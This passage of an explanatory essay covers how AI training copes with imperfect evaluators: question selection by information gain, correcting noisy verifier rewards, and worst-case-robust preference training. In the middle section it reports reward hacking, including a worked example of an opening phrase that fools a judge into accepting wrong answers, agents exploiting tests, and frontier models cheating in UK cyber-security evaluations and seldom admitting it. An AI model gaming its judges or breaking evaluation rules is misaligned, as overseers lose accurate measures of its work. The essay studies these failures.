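H(q | Q) − E_ω[H(q | ω, Q)].

H is entropy (a measure of uncertainty in bits), q is the person's answer, and ω is her true preferences. The first term is the robot's uncertainty about her answer. The second is the uncertainty that would remain even if the robot knew her preferences, because her choice is partly random.

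Suppose the robot thinks both answers are equally likely, so the first term is 1 bit. If she can't tell the options apart, the second term is also 1 bit and the question provides no information. If she picks the option she prefers 73% of the time, the question provides 0.16 bits. An easier question, where she picks it 95% of the time, provides 0.71 bits, more than four times as much.

The robot can also offer "about equal" as an answer, which reduced the number of wrong answers in simulations. If the burden of each question is measured in the same units as its value, the best rule is to stop asking as soon as no question's value exceeds its burden.

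In a user study, 15 people answered questions about a simulated car and a simulated robot that tossed objects, and 12 answered questions about a real robot arm. They found the questions chosen by information gain significantly easier. In the two simulations, they also preferred the behaviour that the robot learned from those questions. The method relies on an accurate model of how people choose, so its predictions of which questions a particular person finds easy may be wrong.

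### Do automatic checkers come closer?

For mathematics and code, developers can often replace the human judge with a program that compares a final answer with the correct one or runs tests. The program is cheap and works without fatigue, but it can still make mistakes. A strict checker may reject 12/36 because its answer key has 1/3. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) cites an analysis in which more than 38% of the answers that such a checker rejected were correct. Language models acting as judges can be too lenient. In another study cited in the paper, their false-positive rate was between 35% and 66.8% when an answer began with a promise to solve the problem step by step.

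Cai and colleagues model a checker by the probability ρ₀ that it accepts a wrong answer and the probability ρ₁ that it rejects a correct one. If the true reward R\* is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the average observed reward is

(1 − ρ₀ − ρ₁)R\* + ρ₀.

If an evaluator marks 10% of wrong answers as correct (ρ₀) and 30% of correct answers as wrong (ρ₁), correct answers receive an average reward of 0.7 and wrong ones 0.1. Correct answers still score higher, but the gap is 0.6 instead of the oracle's 1, so the learner needs more attempts to detect it.

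If the error rates are known, subtracting ρ₀ from each reward and dividing by 1 − ρ₀ − ρ₁ makes the rewards correct on average. In this case, an accepted answer gets 1.5 and a rejected one gets −0.17. Correct answers then average 0.7 × 1.5 − 0.3 × 0.17, or about 1, and wrong ones average 0. Cai and colleagues also give a method that adjusts the training updates and needs only ρ₁. To estimate ρ₁, they have a small language model recheck a random sample of rejected answers.

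Models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters were trained and tested on six sets of mathematics problems. Both corrections for reward errors consistently beat uncorrected training and came close to training with error-free rewards. The second correction was more stable when errors were common.

The formula assumes that every wrong answer has the same chance of acceptance, but a learner can raise its reward by finding wrong answers that are accepted more often. Suppose a model gets 30% of problems right, and a certain opening phrase raises the acceptance rate of wrong answers from 5% to 50%. Adding the phrase raises the model's average reward from 0.34 to 0.65. Without the phrase, it would have to get 63% of problems right to earn the same reward. Cai and colleagues report that their corrections still worked in tests where the error rate varied, but they acknowledge that some bias remains in such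 cases.

Tests for code have a similar weakness, because a program can pass them without doing what the user wanted. *SpecBench* (2026) therefore uses one set of tests that coding agents can see and a hidden set that represents the true objective. It also cites a 2026 benchmark on which reinforcement learning raised the exploit rate from 0.6% to 13.9%.

Agents also break the rules of their evaluations. NIST, the US standards institute, has found agents solving test problems with information they weren't supposed to have, and human reviewers confirmed these cases. Britain's AI Security Institute looked for actions that were out of bounds or explicitly forbidden, in evaluations where nobody had prompted the models to cheat. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports that all five frontier models in the institute's cyber-security tests cheated, and that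 when asked afterwards, they said it was wrong less than half the time. The institute used an automated monitor that can miss cases, so its figures are lower bounds.

A formal proof checker such as Lean comes closest to an oracle, but only for checking whether a proof establishes a given formal statement. A person still has to judge whether that statement means what the mathematician intended.

### Training for the worst plausible judge

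Correcting an evaluator's errors requires a model of those errors. Li, Gaur and Aggarwal (2026), in *Oracle-Robust Online Alignment for Large Language Models*, assume only a limit on their size. Let P\*(z) be the probability that the available evaluator prefers the first of two responses in a comparison z. The ideal evaluator's probability could be anything within ρ of it:

|P(z) − P\*(z)| ≤ ρ.

The learner then minimises its loss under the worst evaluator in this range. The loss is low when the policy has raised the probability of the preferred response relative to the other, compared with the reference model it started from. If h is the logarithm of that relative change, reversing the evaluator's choice changes the loss by β|h|, where β is a constant in the training method. Moving the evaluator's probability by ρ can therefore add at most ρβ|h|. The worst-case objective is

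ordinary loss + ρβ × (average of |h|).

The second term penalises the policy for strongly favouring one response over another, since that would be harmful if the evaluator were wrong. Li and colleagues prove that their algorithm approaches a point where small changes no longer help, though this may not be the best policy overall. Halving the tolerance in their measure of closeness to such a point takes about four times as many comparisons.

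The method was tested on a small problem with 12 possible responses per prompt and an evaluator biased toward irrelevant stylistic features. The table gives the results for ρ = 0.075.

| Training | Loss, ideal evaluator | Loss, worst evaluator | Average of \|h\| |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.6923 | 0.6960 | 0.4928 |
| Robust | 0.6931 | 0.6932 | 0.0025 |

The robust policy has a lower worst-case loss, as intended, but it is almost identical to the reference model. Its loss is 0.6931, which matches ln 2 to four decimal places. A policy that never leaves the reference model has that same loss, because h = 0 for every comparison. The robust policy's average |h| of 0.0025 corresponds to changing the relative probability of two responses by about a quarter of one percent, compared with a factor of about 1.6 for ordinary training. Ordinary training learned a little about the ideal evaluator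 but did worse than no training under the worst one.

Nobody knows the right value of ρ in practice, so Li and colleagues choose it by testing several values on validation data. A large value can remove any reason to learn. For example, if the evaluator prefers one menu to another 57% of the time and ρ is 0.075, the range includes an evaluator with no preference between them. If that is true of every comparison, no policy can have a lower worst-case loss than the reference model.
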